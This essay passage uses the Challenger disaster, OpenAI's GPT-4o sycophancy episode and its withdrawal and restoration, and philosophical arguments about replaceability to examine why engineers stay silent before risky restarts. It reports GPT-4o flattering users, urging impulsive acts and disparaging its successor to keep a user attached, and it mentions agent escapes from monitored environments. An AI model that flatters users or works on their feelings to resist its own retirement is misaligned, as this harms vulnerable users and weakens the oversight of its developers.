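Thiokol's objections did not reach the people who made the final decision. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but their conversation was about the ships that would recover the boosters. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known about the objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

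### The demand for proof

In a normal readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready, but on 27 January its engineers faced the opposite burden. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. He did not notice the change until several days after the meeting.

When an engineer who doubts that a system should be switched back on has to prove that it is unsafe, admitting "I don't know" counts against her. She may also spend the meeting looking for evidence that nobody has, and forget to ask the people who want to switch it on for theirs.

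The demand was also impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints had not failed, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers needed to show that the risk was too high, and they had more evidence for that than they realised.

The managers had looked only at flights on which heat had damaged the rings. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so temperature seemed not to matter. The Presidential Commission added the flights with no damage:

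| Temperature of the rings | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the cold flights would be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 840/255,024,

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission could see the results before it grouped the flights. Damage to a ring was also much more common than a complete failure of the seal. Even so, it would have been a far better answer to the request for numbers than the one Boisjoly could give. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the comparison, according to the Commission. A doubter who cannot quantify her worry may need an hour with the data more than she needs courage.

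Cautious wording can also make an objection hard to recognise. On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice covered parts of the pad, and managers at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, thought it unsafe to fly. Rockwell's representative told NASA that the company could not assure that the launch was safe. The NASA engineer Horace Lamberth did not take this as a "no-go". The commission that investigated the accident found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, though it also criticised NASA's response and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. Engineers learn to claim only what they know, but when a meeting has to decide whether to go ahead, they also need to say clearly whether they object.

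### Deadlines and rank

Under a deadline, work goes ahead unless somebody stops it. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 with difficulty and planned 15 for 1986. The Presidential Commission thought that commitments to customers may sometimes have obscured engineering concerns. Crews on later missions were going to run short of training time, and the astronaut Henry Hartsfield testified that for the first time "somebody was going to have to stand up" and ask for a delay.

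Objecting is unpleasant because it causes an immediate delay that people can blame on the objector, whereas an accident may never happen. Deadlines also leave doubters less time to strengthen their case. Before the Challenger accident, Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get better data on cold O-rings. Tiredness adds to these pressures. Some contract workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious fuelling incident on another shuttle three weeks before the accident.

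AI companies face a milder version of this when they pause training, because an engineer who asks for another week is asking colleagues to keep their work on hold.

Boisjoly deferred to his managers partly on principle. He testified that managers had the right to take an engineer's advice and then decide, so he saw no point in doing more once they had heard him. His deference hid the engineers' disagreement from NASA, though many people would call it proper professional conduct. NASA's managers could not hear the discussion during the break, and when nobody answered Reinartz's question, they took the silence for agreement. Boisjoly could have accepted his managers' right to decide and still told NASA that he disagreed.

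The Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, so the people left to defend the engineers' view worked for a company that wanted to keep its customer.

### How people get used to warning signs

The original design of the joint assumed that hot gas would not erode the O-rings. By January 1986, NASA and Thiokol treated erosion as an ordinary feature of flight:

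| Date | What the engineers knew | What NASA or Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Gas had eroded a ring, and analysis put the worst case at 0.090 inches | Accepted the risk, because a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in a test |
| February 1985 | Gas had got past the first ring on the coldest flight | Judged the condition acceptable |
| July 1985 | A first ring near the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each one |
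| December 1985 | Engineers were still working on a repair | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system |
| 23 January 1986 | There was still no repair | An entry marked the problem closed, which managers later called an error |

Each decision built on the previous one. A little erosion was judged acceptable because the ring had held, and then more was judged acceptable because it was not much worse. When the Commission asked why Thiokol had wanted to close a problem it was still trying to solve, the engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

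Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round makes the next seem safer. The 24 successful flights that Mulloy mentioned were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. By the rule of three, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.99^24, or about 79%.

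The people who opposed the launch had gone along with some of these decisions. McDonald sent NASA the December request to close the problem. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that flying "without fear of failure" had been a mistake and warned of loss of life, but he was still comfortable with launches under normal conditions. Robert Ebeling, who called the engineers together on 27 January, had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

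AI companies could make the same mistake with escapes that do little harm. After three or four, staff might start to see escapes as something the monitors handle. OpenAI mostly did the opposite in 2026, tightening its rules after the July and September incidents. But it also rated its long-horizon model's shutdown command as low severity, even though the command did no damage only because it timed out. Engineers who grade near misses by their outcomes will tend to underestimate how serious they are.

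### Did the managers knowingly take the risk?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organisation. A simpler, competing explanation is that the managers knew the launch was dangerous and approved it to stay on schedule.

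Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, calls the simpler view the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the likely punishment. She accepts that it fits some cases, including the Ford Pinto, where executives compared the cost of a redesign with the value of the lives it would save. But she thinks researchers have assumed the model far more often than they have tested it. In one review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two showed that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers made choices that seemed reasonable to them because the organisation's history and culture had shaped what they considered normal.

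She also disputes that they broke the rules. She told Times Higher Education that what she had first taken for violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". The Commission disagreed on at least one point, finding that NASA's procedures required managers at Marshall to report the launch constraint to the level above, and that the managers had not done so effectively.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book on the disaster, Allinson (1998) argues that calling the launch a mistake excuses the people who chose it. NASA had selected Thiokol's joint even though, he writes, it ranked lowest of four designs on engineering. The managers did not tell the crew about the engineers' warnings. He also rejects the claim that the rings had a safety margin, using Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the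 way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Allinson thinks the danger obliged middle managers to report the argument to their superiors, even if the rules did not.

The testimony does not show that anyone expected the shuttle to be lost. Mason recalled tests in which a badly damaged ring had still sealed, and Mulloy and Hardy thought the second ring would hold if the first failed. This supports Vaughan's account of what they believed. But NASA had officially classed the joint as having no backup since 1982, so Mulloy and Hardy were relying on a second ring that their own organisation had told them not to count on. People can be responsible for a belief they should have checked, so Allinson can be right about blame without Vaughan being wrong about motives. The Commission's findings fit both accounts. It thought NASA and Thiokol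 had grown used to erosion, and also that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

On Vaughan's account, the colleagues who reassure an engineer may be sincere. If she expects silence to come from bad managers, she will look for bad faith and may relax when she finds none. It would be more useful to ask what the team would have thought of the same warning a year ago, before it had seen several others.

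### Shares, rivals and secrecy in AI companies

Staff at AI companies have unusual financial reasons to keep quiet. Employers often pay them partly in shares that become theirs over several years, and people who leave early usually lose the rest. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go public within a year, according to The Irish Times.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and thinks objecting to a restart would raise her chance of losing her job by 3 percentage points. By that estimate, objecting costs her $30,000 on average. If a stock market listing triples the value of her shares, the cost rises to $90,000, though the danger from the system has not changed. The shares also give her a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company. But the most she can lose is the value of her shares, and strangers could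 lose much more, so her financial interest in safety is weaker than theirs. Neither The Irish Times nor Axios describes an engineer who kept quiet about a restart for this reason, though few people would admit to it.

Competition can make an engineer who asks for another week of tests seem to be helping a rival. She might even half believe it, especially if she thinks the rival is less careful. Chinese companies have produced competitive models, and American executives worry about falling behind if they slow down. The Irish Times also reports that companies feared that agreeing on a pause could get them into trouble under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The worry about falling behind is legitimate, but it applies to every delay at every company, so it cannot show whether a particular system is ready. Competition can also favour caution. In July 1985, Boisjoly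 warned his managers that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem soon.

Loyalty to a mission may also keep engineers silent, though this is harder to document. Several of the leading AI companies began as idealistic research laboratories, and someone who joined because she wanted a careful company to lead the field may feel that delaying its work betrays that aim. The Commission thought the "can-do" attitude that had put people on the Moon also drew NASA's resources away from mundane, necessary work. Idealism can just as easily make people protest if they come to believe their employer has abandoned the mission.

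AI companies limit who can see sensitive material, so an engineer may be unable to find out whether colleagues on other teams share her doubt, or to check a claim that another team has tested for the problem. Information can also be held back without deliberate secrecy. At NASA, the history of damaged O-rings only partly reached the top of the organisation because managers lower down treated the problem as their own responsibility.

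Concern for reputation also keeps people silent. Connor Leahy told the newspaper that people had long avoided speaking publicly about AI risk because they were "very scared" of seeming alarmist or extreme. Leahy works for ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, so he has an interest in presenting the recent protests as a breakthrough. But the private group chats suggest many employees had been saying more to each other than to the public.

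### Researchers who can afford to speak

Some AI researchers are much freer to speak than the engineers at Thiokol were. Curi (Axios, 2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for the best researchers has pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also offer these researchers favourable vesting terms and let them post fairly freely on social media, and some researchers have used that freedom to oppose their employers' strategy.

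Researchers who raised objections have had results. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a California bill on independent auditing. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on pacing AI development. OpenAI's spokesperson agreed there was a lot of internal debate, but said the company based its policy on what it saw in its own technology. Political pressure on executives had also grown, so the researchers were probably not the only cause of these changes.

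Fear does not seem to silence everyone in the industry, since employees spoke bluntly in September. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down.

But engineers are not equally free to speak up. A famous researcher with several job offers can survive an argument that might end the career of someone who maintains a monitoring system and whose visa depends on her employer. The firing of three OpenAI employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information may also have made others more careful, whether or not the firings were justified.

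General warnings are also easier to give than specific ones. An engineer can say that the industry should slow down without criticizing any colleague, but to oppose a planned restart, she has to tell the people who made the repair that she does not think it is good enough. OpenAI resumed its frontier training about three weeks after the September protests began, and no employee is on record as objecting.

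## Whether users' demand for a withdrawn system settles the matter

Some of the pressure to bring a system back comes from its users. Their demand is harder to resist than a deadline because it looks like a justification. If adults ask for the return of a system they know well, an engineer who objects seems to be overruling them about their own lives. OpenAI faced this demand in August 2025, when it withdrew GPT-4o, which many people had come to treat as a friend. It restored the model within days.

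### GPT-4o from release to retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep it.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Rolled out an update that flattered users |
| 27–29 April 2025 | Changed the model's standing instructions, then put users back on an earlier version |
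| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 |
| 8–12 August 2025 | Promised GPT-4o to Plus subscribers, then restored it for everyone who paid |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced the retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the last access within ChatGPT, through customised chatbots that organisations had built |

The trouble in April began in training, when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was one of several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Together, the company thinks, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

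Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests and an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people on the old one. The results of both looked good, but some of the expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the trial users liked the model, and a week later called that "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch tests had measured sycophancy. OpenAI had admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

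Employees later described a more definite warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI's post states that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it. Both accounts could be true if the team never recorded its concern in the formal results. The people weighing the evidence would then have seen only a vague unease, even though the team had been discussing a specific fault. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, writes that management approved the release to favour engagement figures.

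OpenAI made the repair by restoring an older version, from March, which The Decoder notes also had problems with sycophancy. An earlier version is not safe just because it predates the fault people noticed.

### What a tester's impression is worth

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers' judgment. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic, arguing that odd models are common, that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad, and that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other signals to check.

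Counting signals is a poor way to weigh them, though. A hundred tests of mathematics and coding don't measure flattery, and the user trial was misleading because a flattering model would tend to do well in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of updates make a model seriously sycophantic, and that users prefer a sycophantic update to the old version 80% of the time and a sound update 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 updates, 80 sycophantic ones and 540 sound ones would win the trial. An update that wins therefore has about a 13% chance of being seriously sycophantic, up from 10% before the trial.

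Now add the testers. If they sense something wrong with half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, they would flag 40 and 54 of the winners. The chance that a flagged winner is sycophantic is

40/(40 + 54), or about 43%.

In the earlier example about the value of a delay, a chance of about 2% was enough to justify more testing.

The result depends heavily on how often testers object to good updates. If they flag half of those as well, their objections carry no information and the chance stays at 13%. A company could measure this by recording testers' impressions before every launch and comparing them with what happens after it. But OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, too few to establish anyone's track record.

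Turning the impression into a measurement would have been quicker. A tester who thinks a model agrees too readily can write 100 messages in which the user is plainly mistaken and send them to both versions. If the old version endorses the mistake 12 times and the new one 31 times, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. The test might take her a day. She can't run one for every slight worry, and some qualities are hard to measure this way, but a launch can usually be delayed a day to test a worry that several experienced people share.

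After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when its metrics look good. That seems right when the metrics could not have detected the fault. When the tests do cover the fault and find nothing, a tester's impression that something is wrong should count for less, though the tester may have noticed something the tests' designers did not think of.

### The return in August

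OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Users began protesting within hours, and The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users* dates the reversal to a day after the removal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced the wider return on Tuesday 12 August. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat, and OpenAI eventually gave 15 days.

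TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. This explains why people wanted the model, but it does not mention the sycophancy that OpenAI had apologised for three months before the return, or any test of whether it had gone. OpenAI had promised in May to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, but that promise may not have applied because the model was not new.

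No OpenAI employee is on record as objecting when the company brought GPT-4o back. The closest any came was on 6 November 2025, when a member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. He later deleted the post. GPT-4o had been back for almost three months by then, so his remark played no part in the decision. The post also gave colleagues little they could act on, because it did not identify who was being harmed or how, and it hurt people who were already afraid of losing the model. A user interviewed for TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* complained of executives and developers "openly mocking" people who had found a way to cope.

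### What users said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6–14 August 2025 with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% a dependence on it for work, with some expressing both. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. Others objected mainly to having no choice. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language, although the coercive group had only 31 posts.

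Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, so the percentages may not be exact. As Lai also found, people wanted the model back for several reasons, some of which would have been just as good if nobody had been attached to it.

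### What the lawsuits allege

By June 2026, at least 18 related suits against OpenAI had been grouped in a single California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Florida also sued that month, alleging that the company had concealed safety risks. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

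The best-known complaints mostly concern GPT-4o before its removal. Alice Carrier, whose mother alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her suicidal thoughts, died on 2 July 2025. Sam Nelson's parents allege that on 31 May 2025 GPT-4o gave him fatal advice about combining drugs. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports OpenAI's reply that he had used a version no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards. These cases bear on whether OpenAI should have offered the model in the first place.

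The case of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado who had come to treat GPT-4o as a confidant, bears on the decision to restore it. Transcripts in his mother's suit, filed in January 2026, show that he greeted the restored model with relief on 12 August 2025. It replied that GPT-5 "didn't love you the way I do". The suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in a long conversation that began on 8 October, and that this led him to take his own life. Harrison Dupré reports in *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back "Inherently Dangerous" GPT-4o* that OpenAI did not immediately respond. Even if every allegation is true, nobody can know what would have happened to him if the model had stayed off.

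### The argument from informed adults

The case for restoring GPT-4o because people asked for it can be set out in five steps:

1. Adults may take risks with their own lives if they understand them.
2. The users who want the system understand its risks.
3. Their request expresses their own choice.
4. The risks fall on them and not on other people.
5. Keeping the system off harms them.

If all five steps hold, a company that refuses is treating its customers like children. OpenAI appeals to something close to the first step when it describes "treating adults like adults" as a principle for ChatGPT. Few people would reject that step outright, so the argument depends mostly on the other four.

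In April, users could not have known the risks, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and conceded that its release notes left too much out. It also admitted that it was only beginning to recognise how many people sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT. By August, anyone who followed the news could have learned that GPT-4o had a history of flattery. But few people who know that a model flatters can predict what months of flattery might do to them during a difficult period.

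Gordon did try to find out. On 28 August he asked ChatGPT about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family was suing OpenAI over his suicide. According to the transcripts, the chatbot first dismissed the story as rumour. When Gordon said that Raine's chats resembled his own, it told him that their relationship was different. He was relying on the system he was worried about for information about its danger. He had also welcomed the model back on 12 August, before he knew about Raine, and his consent then does not automatically cover what came out later.

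The argument also applies only to adults. Restoring GPT-4o to paying customers probably kept some children away from it, but OpenAI did not announce until January 2026 that it had introduced age prediction in most markets.

Users' demand for a withdrawn model may not be entirely their own choice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The transcript in which GPT-4o disparaged its successor is an example. Treating users' approval as a reason to bring the model back was also circular, because OpenAI had trained it partly on what they approved of.

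A system's role in causing its users' attachment cannot be enough to discount what they want, because most attachments are caused by their object. A patient wants to keep her doctor because the doctor has been kind to her, and nobody concludes that her wish is not her own. A model can also influence users to accept its retirement. Sixth Tone describes a woman in China who held a funeral for GPT-4o and had meant to cancel her subscription until the model asked her to think of its successor as their child. If a model's influence makes demands for its return suspect, it also makes her acceptance of the retirement suspect.

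A better test is whether a person would still want the system if she understood how she came to want it. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for a business could easily pass, as could many people who enjoyed its company. Passing would be harder for someone whose other relationships had withered while she used it. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down*, drawing on studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports that for a minority of users, heavy use was associated with loneliness, less contact with people and emotional dependence. This is a correlation, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Engineers can't apply the test to each user, so a good restoration would help users apply it to themselves, with warnings and a real opportunity to leave.

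A model that fuels a user's anger may also harm the person the user is angry with. Carrier's mother alleges that ChatGPT criticised her daughter's partner and urged her daughter to keep talking to it instead of to the people around her. Families also bear the loss when someone dies. Societies accept such indirect harm from alcohol and many other lawful products, though usually with age limits and warnings, so it weakens the argument from users' demand without defeating it.

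Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London quoted by UNB, thinks that losing a human-like AI can cause grief similar to losing a friend or a pet. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists depression, anxiety and feelings of abandonment as other possible harms, and suggests that they may be worse because the company makes the decision alone. It finds few norms requiring companies to offer continuity or help users with the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five online communities, finds no major platform that had deliberately designed an ending for its companions.

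The fifth step is largely correct, but this harm came mainly from the suddenness of the removal. Under the ACM code, leaders should look seriously at alternatives before withdrawing features people depend on, and otherwise help users move to something else. Removing GPT-4o overnight fell well short of that. The rule supports bringing the model back for a fixed period, with notice and help, much more than bringing it back indefinitely. A long return may also deepen attachments and make the second withdrawal worse. Wu found that posts peaked around the retirement in February, which fits that fear, although people may instead have protested harder because this time the loss looked final.

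### Evidence of benefit and permission to impose risk

People who say that users want a system back may mean that it does users good, and that their demand is evidence of this. Or they may mean that users have accepted the risks, so the company may expose them to those risks. Ten thousand requests are better evidence of a benefit than ten, but each person making a request can accept a risk only for herself.

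Demand is also imperfect evidence. The 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each, and people whom a system has badly harmed may be unable to post. Even if every user wants a system back, restoring it can do more harm than good. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500,000 people want a model back because each expects to be among the 999 in 1,000 who would gain. Restoring it would bring 499,500 of them a benefit of 1 unit each and do 2,000 units of harm to each of the other 500, for a net loss of about 500,000 units.

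If safeguards protected 400 of the 500, so that they gained like everyone else, the total would be 499,900 − 200,000, or about +300,000. An engineer might then do more good by working on the safeguards than by opposing the return. OpenAI tried such a safeguard in September 2025, when ChatGPT began switching to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had announced the system on 2 September, but many users objected to losing GPT-4o in the conversations they valued it for. Gordon's alleged conversation began 11 days after the head of ChatGPT publicly confirmed the switching, so if the suit is accurate, the switching did not protect him.

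Evidence of low demand needs as much care as evidence of high demand. OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage includes people on free accounts, who could not choose the model, it understates demand among those who could. And 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be half a million people. The figure is a good reason to think that most customers would not miss the model, but it does not measure how badly the rest would take the loss. Fortune (2026) reports that, a week before the retirement, the hosts of a live podcast with Altman were receiving thousands of messages about GPT-4o. Altman did not mention the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were now something to worry about more.

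Users' demand works best as permission when the risks fall on the users themselves and they understand those risks, and it gives almost no permission for an agent that might break into other companies' computers. If every customer of Claude Fable 5 had wanted it back in June 2026, that would have been a good reason to repair it quickly. It would not have shown that the people whose software an attacker might target with the model's help had agreed to the risk.

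## The argument that someone else would do it

An engineer who thinks a restart is wrong may hear that there is no point in refusing to help, because a colleague will do the work if she doesn't. This is the replaceability argument. People who use it can admit that the restart will do harm, since they claim only that her refusal would not prevent it. In a stronger form, the colleague who takes over would be less careful, so refusing would make matters worse. The argument has three steps:

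1. If she refuses, somebody else will do the work, with results at least as bad.
2. Her refusal therefore won't improve the outcome.
3. Doing something is not wrong if refusing to do it would not improve the outcome.

The first step is a factual claim about her workplace and is often less certain than it sounds. The third is a moral claim that philosophers have disputed since the 1970s.

### George and the weapons laboratory

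In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that the research will go on without him and that the man next in line would pursue it with more enthusiasm.

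If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams denied that this was obvious. He thought each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, which a theory that counts only outcomes cannot explain. George has also built part of his life around his opposition to these weapons. Under the theory, he would have to abandon that opposition whenever other people's plans meant that keeping it would lead to worse outcomes, and Williams called that an attack on his integrity.

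George would do good in the job mainly by working slowly, which means deceiving his employers. An engineer deceives nobody if she helps with a restart in order to do it carefully, so her case for taking part is stronger than George's.

Integrity is a weaker reason when strangers bear the consequences. If an engineer's replacement skips a check that she would have made, her clear conscience doesn't help the people whose data an escaped agent steals. Jonathan Glover took this worry seriously in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He thought that outcomes mattered a great deal, but that people who claim to make no difference often miscalculate them.

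### Harm that people do together

Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover held that each bandit has done a hundredth of the noticeable harm to every villager, which adds up to one whole lunch per bandit. Twenty engineers who each loosened one safeguard a little before a restart would be in a similar position.

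He made an exception for all-or-nothing thresholds, such as elections, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing. A restart can be like this, because the system comes back once enough people have done their part.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. An engineer therefore can't excuse her part in a harmful restart by pointing to a colleague who would have replaced her, when the colleague could say the same about her.

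Parfit accepted some reasoning about replacements. In another of his examples, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. If I am one of the four, a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people on my own, I should go and save the ten. A safety engineer who is thinking of moving to a regulator may also consider who would take over her job. But she can't use a replacement to excuse a harm that she and the replacement would both be wrong to cause.

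Parfit's principle applies when the acts together cause harm. An engineer who only suspects that a restart is a mistake has a weaker reason to refuse than one who can describe how it will hurt people.

### Eight specialists out of ten

Suppose a company can restart a system only if at least eight of its ten specialists do their part, and it cannot find replacements in time. Each specialist can correctly say that her refusal alone would not prevent the restart, but any three of them could prevent it by refusing together.

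Her refusal decides the matter when exactly two of the other nine also refuse. If each of the nine refuses independently with probability p, the chance of this is

36 × p² × (1 − p)⁷.

| Chance that each colleague refuses | Chance that her refusal decides the matter |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 7% |

If the restart would do 100 units of net harm and each colleague has a 10% chance of refusing, her refusal prevents 17 units of harm on average. Parfit listed ignoring small chances as a common mistake in moral arithmetic, and a 17% chance is not even small. The average harm she prevents falls again at the bottom of the table because so many colleagues would refuse that the restart would probably stop without her.

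A specialist can also find out what her colleagues think. If two others are ready to refuse, her refusal decides the matter. Nobody wants to be the only one to refuse, so each could tell someone they all trust that she will refuse if at least two others will. The pledges take effect only if at least three people make them, so a specialist whose colleagues all want to go ahead loses nothing by pledging.

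The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the restart may be a good one. If each of the ten specialists has the earlier 16% chance of misjudging it, there is about an 82% chance that at least one will wrongly want to block it. If three must object to block it, the chance of wrongly blocking it falls to about 20%. Requiring three objectors gives some protection against a single overanxious engineer, though less if the three persuaded one another before they looked at the evidence.

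Companies can become less dependent on their current specialists by training more people or automating the work. If AI agents could do the work of four specialists, the company would need only four of the ten people, so it would take seven refusals to prevent a restart. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, describes researchers as irreplaceable for now but making themselves obsolete. Refusals may only delay a restart until the company finds other people, but a delay of a few weeks may be all the specialists want if they think the system needs more testing.

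### When companies use the argument

A company may also argue that it should go ahead because a less careful company will if it doesn't. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, attributed this reasoning to Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes him as writing that the company's people "believe no one else will act responsibly". Anthropic has stated a milder version of this argument, the worry that the least careful developers could set the pace.

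The comparison is easy to get wrong, because a careful company that goes ahead does not usually replace the careless one. Both then run dangerous systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that the careless company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster this year and the careful one a 4% chance. If the careful company stops, the total risk is 10%. If it continues and the two risks are independent, the total is

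1 − (0.96 × 0.90) = 13.6%.

Continuing is safer only if the careful company's presence lowers its rival's risk from 10% to below about 6%. The company might achieve this by publishing safety methods that the rival adopts, or by persuading governments to regulate both. But its presence might also raise the rival's risk by making the rival hurry.

Every company can make this argument about the others, and most will think they are the careful one. If three companies would each prefer that all of them stop, they may still all continue because each fears the other two won't stop.

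A refusal in 2026 partly supports the argument. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. According to Lovely, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others reached deals for classified work, and Google's deal allowed "any lawful use", so the Pentagon got AI without Anthropic. But the government also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it had only used for companies tied to adversaries. Officials are unlikely to have done that if the refusal had made no difference to them.

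The argument is weaker for a restart than for a decision to leave the industry. A company that tests a repair for another two weeks does not give up its place to a rival. The restart may also cause harm that no rival would otherwise cause. For example, if an agent escapes through a gap in OpenAI's network, it does so because OpenAI ran it there.

Claude Fable 5 is an exception. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, keeping Fable 5 off would have denied attackers very little. This is the strongest form of the replaceability argument because it concerns a particular ability and is much easier for other people to check than the claim that "someone will build this anyway."

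### Staying, refusing a task and resigning

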